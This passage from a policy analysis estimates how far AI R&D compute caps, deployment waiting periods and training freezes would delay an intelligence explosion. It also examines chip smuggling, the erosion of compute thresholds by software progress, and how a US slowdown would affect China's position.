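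$$N = f^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\; k^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

Because E drops out, the factor N is the same at every level of capability, and the rest of takeoff lasts N times as long. The full simulation gave roughly the same result. With median inputs, N stayed between 5.2 and about 6 regardless of when the cut came.

Suppose k = 10, f = 4 and β = 1. Research effort falls fourfold rather than tenfold because the developer keeps its human staff and drops its least useful experiments first. N is then the square root of 40, or about 6.3. At any given capability, the developer with fewer chips has software 10/6.3, or 1.6, times as efficient, because it needed better software to get there. It has therefore used up more of the easy ideas, so the next one is 1.6 times harder to find. Multiplying the fourfold loss of effort by the 1.6-fold rise in difficulty gives the same value of N.

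If β = 0, ideas never get harder to find and N = f. The developer can make up for its missing training compute with a one-off improvement in software, so only the slower research has a lasting effect. If β is very large, software hardly improves and N approaches k, so cutting the developer's chips to a tenth cuts its speed to about a tenth.

The next table gives N for a tenfold cut. All the inputs are illustrative.

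| Research effort falls by a factor of | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fall) | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.3 |

Whether AI researchers need many experiments is disputed. In the top row, they need none, so the cut doesn't slow research at all. Takeoff still becomes about three times slower at β = 1, because the company has to train its models on a tenth of the chips. Someone who thinks experiments are unimportant therefore has good reason to doubt a cap on experiments alone, but less reason to doubt a cap on all R&D compute.

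### A cap on the share of compute

Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15% cap on capabilities research would cause a delay of roughly a year. The company in their example starts at 64%, so the cap would cut its share 4.3-fold. If research effort falls 2.4-fold and β = 1, takeoff would be about three times slower according to the formula.

But the formula holds the stock of chips fixed, and a company that keeps buying chips outgrows a percentage cap. If its computing power grows fourfold a year, like OpenAI's, its research compute returns to the old level after about 13 months. From then on, the company can do everything it would have done without the cap about 13 months late, and probably somewhat sooner, since it also did some research in the meantime. The cap therefore can't delay anything by more than about 13 months, even if it stays in force for a decade.

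If computing power grows by a factor G each year, the longest delay from a k-fold cut is

$$\text{maximum delay in years} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln G}$$

| Share left for capabilities research | Size of the cut from 64% | Longest delay if compute grows 4-fold a year | Longest delay if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.3-fold | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 6.4-fold | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |
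| 5% | 12.8-fold | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 64-fold | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |

Larsen and Dean's figure of one year is close to the most time a cap could gain when the supply of chips is growing fast. The table also shows that a harsher cap adds little. Cutting the share from 15% to 5% removes two thirds of the remaining research chips and gains at most another ten months at fourfold growth. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect.

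China offers a rough check on this. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts US AI compute at about nine times China's. If compute grows fourfold a year, a gap that size would put China at most 19 months behind. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. The comparison is loose, because national totals include chips not used for frontier research, but it fits the idea that a company with far fewer chips falls a year or so behind and then advances at the same pace.

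The same cap would buy more time if the supply of chips grew more slowly. Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in a company's compute to add a year to the time needed for the next expansion. If compute growth fell to twofold a year, the most time the 15% cap could buy would rise to about two years. Companies could offset this for a year or two by moving more of their chips into training, but a cap on all capabilities research would prevent that.

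Even so, a fixed percentage mostly gives a fixed delay, not a takeoff that is several times slower throughout.

### Why a waiting period buys so little

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) test waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait, the length Anthropic has adopted, delayed it by 37 days. They say the delays are this short mainly because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is usually not much worse than the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

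Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and each takes twelve months of work at the original speed. The first generation takes twelve months, the second six, the third three, and so on. Now add a two-month wait before each generation can be used. When the first generation is ready, researchers spend two months working on its successor at the old speed. The remaining ten months' worth of work takes five months at the new speed, so the second generation takes seven months instead of six.

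| Generation | Months to make it, no wait | Months to make it, two-month wait | Total delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 month |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 months |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 months |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 months |
| 6 | 0.375 | 1 | 4.4 months |

At first, each two-month wait costs only one month, because the old model does half as much work as the new one would have done. In general, if a new model makes research m times as fast, a wait of w days costs

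$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

days per generation. A 60-day wait costs 30 days if the new model doubles the speed of research, and only ten if it makes research 20% faster. The formula stops working once generations arrive faster than the wait ends. From the fifth generation on, developers are always using models at least two generations old. The wait then adds fewer days per generation, but the generations are so short that it slows progress by a larger factor. The sixth takes almost three times as long as it would have without the rule.

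By the sixth generation, the two-month wait causes a total delay of about 133 days, and a 14-day wait causes one of 35 days. These figures are very close to Gould and Bostock's results, but only by coincidence, because the inputs are invented. The example still shows how a wait can delay superintelligence by more than its own length, yet only by a few months.

The mathematician Olle Häggström made a cruder estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed that AI needs six more generations before Anthropic can no longer stop it, and that nothing improves during the waits. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous to Anthropic and still finds the offer hopelessly small. If research continues at half speed during each wait, the total delay falls to 42 days.

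A government could block training as well as internal use during the waiting period. The forum writer annawang (2026) considered this in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* and decided against it, because developers would submit fewer intermediate versions of their models for safety testing if each one held up training, and better algorithms would accumulate until training resumed. Her proposal lets developers keep training a model during the waiting period, which improves the testing but gains less time.

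Postponing a training run gains even less time if the research continues. Lifland reports that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The equation for E helps explain why the delay is so short. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, six weeks of training done a year ago account for about 2% of the total now. A developer that had missed those weeks would catch up in about four days.

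Even the figure of two or three days depends on Anthropic's account of its schedule. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date. It still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

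The main estimates compare as follows.

| Rule | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
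| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The same wait is estimated to delay later milestones more, because the delays accumulate. A longer wait would add more delay, but in the invented example, even the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested would delay the sixth generation by just under 15 months.

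### Time early in takeoff and time late in it

Two rules can delay a takeoff by the same number of months but at different stages. Under a constant limit on the share of compute, most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability, according to Lifland and colleagues. They think this is the wrong stage to add time, because late in an intelligence explosion, going too fast is more dangerous and the available AI is more helpful for safety research and governing. Compared with their compute limits, a nine-month wait allows faster progress at low capability and slower progress at high capability.

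Lifland and colleagues find that starting a cap earlier mainly postpones the automation of coding and lengthens the takeoff that follows by less, because of the ceiling on delay. If a company's chips grow fourfold a year and a 15% cap begins two years before takeoff, the company will be back to its old amount of research compute before takeoff starts. Takeoff then comes about a year late and runs at close to its normal speed. Governments and the public get another year to prepare, but little more time between the first very capable systems and superintelligence.

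*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, published in June 2026, also argues that a pause does not maximise the time spent at the most critical levels of capability. It recommends limits on R&D compute that governments can adjust as AI advances, together with a tax on the use of AI above a certain capability.

A pause can also delay progress by less than its full length. One way to enforce a pause would be to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. But Lifland and colleagues warn that companies could generate training data in advance and save it for the end of the pause, and that human engineers could keep making the existing models cheaper to run. Both would speed up progress in the first months after training resumed.

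A freeze on the models used in research would delay the end of takeoff most. It would bar companies from using any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research, however long they wait. In the invented example, a freeze at the first generation makes every later generation take six months. The second arrives on time, the third is three months late, and the sixth is more than a year late. Unlike a waiting period, a freeze keeps adding delay for as long as it lasts, because the AI doing the research never gets better.

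In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) rate compute caps about as highly as waits and freezes, or slightly higher. Politics aside, they would combine a cap with a wait or freeze, since the cap slows progress immediately and the wait or freeze keeps slowing it later. If one were much easier to pass, they would push for that one.

### How far to trust the estimates

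The figures for waiting periods agree well, but they are not independent, because Lifland and Gould and Bostock both used the AI Futures Project's model. Their agreement is some evidence that nobody made a gross error in setting up the calculation, but little evidence that AI research works the way the model assumes. The tenfold-cut analysis used a modified version of the same model, and Larsen and Dean belong to the group that built it.

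Most of the uncertainty in the result for a tenfold cut in compute comes from the current pace of software progress, which nobody measures well. The other important input, how strongly that progress responds to compute for experiments, rests on the group's poll of AI researchers. Researchers can presumably say how often they wait for chips today, but it is much harder for them to judge what would happen with a tenth of the chips and thousands of AI colleagues. The analysis also assumes that a given percentage cut in compute always has the same percentage effect on research, and its author doubts that this holds over a tenfold range.

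The model also simplifies by treating all training as one continuous run, so a company never has to train a new model from scratch. In practice companies sometimes do, and that takes far longer with a tenth of the chips. The author therefore thinks a real tenfold cut would probably slow takeoff somewhat more than the model predicts.

The estimates also assume that automated research will speed up AI a great deal, which Fist and colleagues consider unclear. If the speedup is small, waiting periods will gain almost no time. When each new model makes research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait delays each generation by only about five days. Lifland and colleagues see this as a political advantage, since people who don't expect an intelligence explosion have little reason to oppose a rule that would hardly affect them. A compute cap, by contrast, reduces the research companies can do whether or not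 an explosion is coming.

### Do experiments limit software progress?

The best independent evidence would show what happens to software research when labour grows but the supply of chips doesn't. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed comes closest. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, recounts that Anthropic's staff also informally reported that AI tools had made researchers twelve times as productive. He explains the gap between the two figures by noting that engineers can now write and debug an experiment in hours but still need chips, power and clean data to run it, so the bottleneck moves from programmers to computers.

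If both figures are right, labour has strongly diminishing returns. A twelvefold increase in labour doubles the speed of progress, so each doubling of labour adds only about 21%. But people often overrate how much a tool helps them. If researchers were only three times as productive and progress still doubled in speed, each doubling of labour would add about 55%, and chips would be much less of a constraint. O'Shei also warns that METR's public report leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check which figure is nearer the truth.

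*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill et al., 2025) uses a model separate from the AI Futures Project's. In it, the length of task that AI can complete, called the time horizon, grows in step with compute. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. If compute grows at half the rate, the horizon doubles every eight months and takes four years to grow that much. Slower compute growth therefore delays later milestones more than earlier ones, whereas a single cut followed by normal growth delays them all by the same amount.

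Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on Llama and Qwen, two families of openly available language models. Within each family, models trained with more compute had longer time horizons, and the relationship was about the same in both families even though their algorithms differ. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test the link that matters most for a cap on experiments, which is between compute and the discovery of new algorithms. Models within a family share the same algorithms, so comparing them can't show how much compute it took to discover those algorithms.

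By contrast, Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. If it could have run a million, a tenfold cut in compute would still leave it with 100,000. It is unclear whether they could run enough experiments to stay busy. Many past techniques could have come from small experiments, which supports Forethought's case, but 100,000 researchers might need a great many experiments even if each one is small.

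The effects of compute caps and waiting periods depend on this dispute in opposite ways. If researchers are short of chips for experiments, a cap slows them a lot, but making them wait for a better model delays them little because the model would help only a little. If AI can find better algorithms mostly by reasoning, a new model speeds up research a great deal, so waiting for it causes a longer delay, while a cap slows research less. A government that adopted both rules would probably get some delay whichever side is right.

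## Whether limits on compute can be evaded or outgrown

Estimates of how much delay a compute limit causes assume that developers obey it and that it remains effective. A developer could break the limit by training a model in an undeclared data centre, using smuggled chips or reporting capability research as safety work. Even if everyone obeys, better software lets developers build more capable models with the same computing power, so a limit that is strict when enacted may permit dangerous models a few years later.

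### Chip smuggling and enforcement

The best evidence on evasion comes from US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The interval is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A second calculation, based on the number of sellers inside China and the amount each one sells, gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000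 for the first method.

Other estimates are somewhat lower, but they share data and methods, so they aren't independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Trade statistics, which provide a separate check, show that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

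The smuggled chips are only about 3% of the world's stock, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger to a treaty depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. About 26,000 H100s running at half speed for three months can perform $10^{26}$ operations. The largest training runs had probably passed that size by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A run of $10^{26}$ operations would need only 4% of the estimated smuggled chips, though someone would have to collect them in one place and connect them.

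Enforcement is active but slow. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged the owner of a California computer company with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China (*California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024 (*Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, NDTV Profit). In March, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips, and he pleaded not guilty.

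The authorities can be slow to penalize suspected evasion. American officials began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had helped Chinese buyers get restricted chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but the Commerce Department didn't blacklist it until November 2026, according to Raj in *Explained*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the investigation continues. In a takeoff of two or three years, a penalty that slow might come too late to matter.

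Chinese companies could also legally avoid the export controls by renting chips abroad, which the smuggling estimates don't count. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. It also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rental rule applies to computing power above the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at half their peak speed, 750 H100s would reach the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, $10^{24}$ operations, in about a month. The rule would therefore need a much lower threshold to support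 a cap that strict.

Export controls are an imperfect guide to how well a treaty would work. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers have to fool only one side. Private smuggling would be harder under a treaty that both governments wanted to enforce. But a government that wanted to cheat could build a secret data centre and shield it from the police, which smugglers usually can't do. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state facilities exist yet, but expect governments to have more reason to build them as they recognise how powerful AI could become.

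### Capability work reported as safety work

Customs officers can't catch a company that misreports what it does with its own chips. A cap on capabilities research depends on auditors who can recognise such research, which even Larsen and Dean can't define precisely.

Suppose their 15% cap applies to a company that would otherwise use 64% of its compute for capabilities research, and that the company spends another 10% on capabilities research but reports it as safety work. If its computing power grows fourfold a year, the longest delay the cap could cause falls from about 13 months to eight. The company wouldn't need to lie, because much of the work could plausibly count as either safety or capabilities research. An auditor couldn't tell from the company's logs whether a job would make the next model more capable. Even if the company had to publish its safety research, as Lifland and colleagues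 suggest, it might still do this work if it expected its own models to benefit more than its rivals' would.

### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. The size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor falls at the same rate. Over five years the reduction is

$$3^5 = 243$$

A permitted run of $10^{24}$ operations would then produce a model as capable as one that takes $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations today. A run of $10^{22}$ operations, which needs no approval under the treaty's lower threshold, would match one that takes $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ today, more than half of what DeepSeek used for R1.

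The treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. As training becomes more efficient, that limit would have to fall to one chip after two and a half years, and to a fifteenth of a chip after five, to provide the same protection. The computing power a dollar buys also doubled every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021, and at that rate would quadruple in five years. Together, the two trends would let about $500 of hardware train what took $500,000 of hardware in 2025. Scher and colleagues worry that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think it would be wrong to try.

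The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues' (2024) study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates vary widely.

| Estimate | Fall in compute for the same capability, per year | Fall over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Low end for open models, adjusted for hardware prices | 1.5-fold | 9-fold |
| Central estimate for the same models | 3.2-fold | 350-fold |
| Models at the frontier of capability | 6-fold | 7,800-fold |
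| Models with the most efficient algorithms | 9-fold | 59,000-fold |
| Cheapest model to reach each level | 60-fold | 780 million-fold |

The first two rows come from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which gives a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. These rows measure the compute needed to run a model rather than train it, but the central figure is close to Ho and colleagues' result for training. The next two come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), where the ninefold estimate has a range of 3 to 40. The last comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

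The 60-fold rate is a poor basis for a five-year projection because it measures how quickly later developers catch up with a level that others have already reached, which they can do partly by training small models on the outputs of larger ones. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-up algorithmic progress* considered 60-fold an overestimate for several reasons, though he also thought threefold was too low. The sixfold estimate leaves out models trained by copying larger ones, so copying can't explain the whole gap between threefold and 60-fold. The 4.5-month doubling time used by Chan and colleagues also works out at about sixfold a year.

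Under a worldwide cap, developers could still copy existing models, which MIRI's treaty would leave in use, so they might match today's best models with much less compute fairly soon. Going further would require new discoveries, since there would be no stronger model to copy. The lower estimates are probably a better guide to this later progress, which matters more for superintelligence.

### Whether the gains depend on large-scale compute

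All these estimates come from years when developers were also greatly increasing the compute they used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined how much of the improvement would have occurred without that growth. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of recent years and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute small models needed by less than tenfold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

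The explanation seems to be that some innovations help more as training runs grow. The most important was the transformer, today's dominant design, which replaced the LSTM. LSTMs needed about eight times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this difference to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimated it at 352-fold. They estimated the total efficiency gain from all innovations since 2012 at 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured in factors of ten, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more at larger scale.

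If the pattern continues, a cap on compute would also slow the software progress that weakens it. Developers would get less out of some new methods, and might overlook those that seem unimpressive in small tests. This is compatible with the finding in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that developers could have discovered many known techniques with little hardware, because a method that is easy to discover on a small computer may still be worth much more on a large one.

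But the result is less reassuring for a cap of $10^{24}$ operations than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation for 2023 stops at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about one-eightieth of the cap. Developers who obeyed the cap would therefore keep almost all the gains in the study and lose only those that future methods deliver above the cap. The result matters more for small clusters and home computers, where software may have improved much more slowly. For runs of $10^{16}$ operations, Gundlach and colleagues suggest a gain of only about 20-fold in a decade.

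Their evidence also has limits. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, while large models have hundreds of billions. Extending the measured trend that far could greatly magnify small errors. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out newer training methods and better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as part of software progress, and estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more.

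### Lowering thresholds and restricting research

A government could keep lowering the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a panel of experts that would revise it regularly. The panel would give new models a broad set of tests and lower the threshold whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. The European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament.

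With threefold annual progress, the panel would have to halve the threshold about every seven and a half months. If it met once a year, it would need to set each threshold at a third of the level that seemed necessary, or a sixth if progress were sixfold. Tests can detect improvements only in models the panel examines, so if a developer kept a better algorithm secret, the panel would not know the threshold had become too high. As the threshold falls, it covers more ordinary computing, eventually including the consumer machines that Scher and colleagues don't want to monitor.

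This is why their treaty also restricts research. They are concerned about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by 7.2-fold, or almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. A jump like that could come with little warning, and a new approach to AI that needed far less compute could make the whole system of chip monitoring obsolete.

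Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so governments could track most of them. Interviews and whistleblowers could expose a large secret project. Inspectors could check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list, and an unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research. But none of these measures would reliably reveal a few researchers working on paper or testing ideas on a small computer.

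AI that can do research makes it much harder to keep limits on compute effective. A group could use the chips it already has to search for better algorithms without hiring scarce experts, and inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. AI already does enough of Anthropic's research that a system that mainly monitors human researchers may come late.

### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

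The concentration of chip supply helps inspectors. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, and Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Governments could therefore register most new chips at a few companies. Such a registry would not cover existing chips, which Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would have to find through supply records, electricity use and inspections.

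The registry would also have to be very accurate. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If inspectors lost track of 1% of those shipments, the missing chips, equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, could complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in about four months.

Counting chips can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The count did not establish where the other 50,000 or so had gone, or whether there was an innocent explanation.

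Inspectors inside a monitored data centre could check whether its chips were training new models or running existing ones. Devices built into the chips might later do some of this work. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that stop after a set number of operations, need a renewable licence or work only in fixed groups. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready to use. None would help with older chips that lacked them unless inspectors could find and modify those chips.

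The distinction between training and running a model may also become less useful. Developers increasingly improve results by giving a trained model more computing power to work through a problem. If enough of a model's ability comes from this, a data centre could become much more capable without a training run above the threshold. Inspectors would then need limits on how people run models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive than limits on training.

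### How long a cap could hold

The life of a fixed cap depends on the margin between the largest permitted training run and the smallest dangerous one. If that margin is M and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the cap lasts

$$t = \frac{\ln M}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. The table starts with the treaty's cap of $10^{24}$ operations. The other two rows are possible requirements with today's software, $10^{26}$ operations (about the size of recent large runs) and $10^{28}$. The last column assumes that someone hides 1,000 H100s from inspectors and runs them at half speed for three months.

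| Annual fall in compute needed | Permitted run equals $10^{26}$ operations today | Permitted run equals $10^{28}$ operations today | Hidden run equals $10^{28}$ operations today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold (slow) | 10.7 years | 21.3 years | 18.2 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 6-fold (fast) | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 60-fold (extreme) | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 1.9 years |

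A fixed cap this strict might hold for ten to twenty years if software improves slowly, but only about three to five if it improves quickly. A looser cap would fail sooner. If software became six times as efficient each year, a cap of $10^{26}$ operations, close to what companies use now, would last at most 2.6 years, even if a dangerous model required $10^{28}$. AI that automated its own research could shorten all these periods, because software would then improve faster each year.

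In this example, hiding 1,000 chips brings the failure forward by only about a year at the threefold rate. Software progress is the bigger problem, and it also makes sites easier to hide. At that rate, work that takes 26,000 chips today would take about 100 in five years. A site with 26,000 chips needs a lot of electricity and equipment, while 100 chips could fit in an ordinary building.

Slowing software research therefore gains more time than tightening the threshold. At the threefold rate, a cap ten times lower lasts another 2.1 years. If limits on research and large experiments instead halved the pace of software progress, so that a threefold fall took two years, every cap would last twice as long, and the 4.2 years in the table would become 8.4.

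Even at the threefold rate, the compute needed would fall 3.5 billion-fold in twenty years, far too much for any fixed threshold to remain effective. A halt as long as the one MIRI proposes would therefore work only if governments also stopped nearly all research that makes AI more efficient, and the ban on that research is the part of the treaty inspectors are least able to verify.

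## Whether a slowdown in one country hands the lead to another

An American compute cap would not bind developers in China. Takeoff speed depends on the world's most capable AI, so critics argue that one country's rules can change who builds superintelligence but not how soon it arrives. In their worst case, the United States slows down by several years but delays superintelligence by only a few months, and a Chinese system ends up more powerful than any American one. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins."

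This argument is strongest if the American lead is short and Chinese companies could progress just as fast without better American models to learn from. Recent estimates allow a rough check of both assumptions.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). The gap may be narrowing. On cybersecurity tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reported.

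Release dates probably understate the US lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds about two months to it because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. If the United States slowed down, the time China needed to reach today's American level would matter more. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the forward-looking gap. It is harder to estimate because it depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

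### How much China learns from American models

Distillation means prompting one model and using its responses to train another. Developers often do this legitimately. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its premium image model into smaller versions (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is about Chinese companies that distil American models without permission. In February, Anthropic disclosed that such campaigns had involved about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and ChinaTalk describes a later campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million.

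ChinaTalk also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress of how much distillation helps Chinese developers. The Institute estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The Institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures.

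ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following, which it prefers to call "drafting" after the way a cyclist rides behind another to avoid the wind, is somewhat larger. A company a few months behind can adopt methods that others have already shown to work, and can buy the datasets and practice tasks used in training for much less once they are no longer new. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of this help.

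The 6.5-month figure is the weakest here, because the Institute had little evidence to calibrate it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed "very mixed". A speaker for Brookings (2026) argued that Chinese developers have fundamental capability of their own, citing the narrow gap between American models and the Chinese model Kimi K3. If distillation helps China less than the Institute thinks, an American slowdown would slow China less.

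American companies now hide their models' full reasoning to try to stop distillation, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. But when a model is used for programming, customers can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. Chinese companies can train on those records, and programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

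### Why the compute ratios differ

Analysts compare different things when they estimate the American advantage in compute. Parrack puts it at nine to one, not 16 to one, and estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. An older estimate by the AI Futures Project gave the United States five times as much as China.

| US advantage | What the estimate compares | Estimated by | Lead this would give |
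|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | Top American developers and Chinese developers | Institute for Progress | 13 months |
| 9-fold | The two countries | Parrack | 11 months |
| 5-fold | The two countries, at an earlier date | AI Futures Project | 8 months |
| 3.5-fold | One leading developer in each country | Parrack | 6 months |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats every ratio the same way. It assumes that computing power grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold, and that both countries have equally good software. An advantage of k then gives a lead of

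$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln 12} \text{ years}$$

The choice between nine and 16 therefore changes the lead by less than three months.

Whether the comparison is between countries or companies matters more. The AI Futures Project expected China to be only three to six months behind despite the fivefold difference, because both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses. But the distinction between countries and companies doesn't fully reconcile the estimates. If American developers together have 16 times as much compute as all their Chinese rivals, a leading American developer should have well over 3.5 times as much as a single Chinese rival, unless that rival holds nearly all of China's share. The analysts probably counted the chips differently.

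### Limits on American research

If a compute cap or waiting period delays American progress, Chinese companies might carry on as before, seven months behind the old American schedule. Or they might depend so heavily on American models that they slow down too, staying seven months behind the American frontier until they can do better alone. ChinaTalk estimates that they would reach that point about 13.5 months behind the old American schedule. The table shows both extremes.

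| Delay to US progress | US lead if China is unaffected | Delay to the world's best AI | US lead if China depends on US models | Delay to the world's best AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 3 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 6 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 5 | 7 months | 1.5 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | China leads by 17 | 7 months | China leads by 10.5 | 13.5 months |

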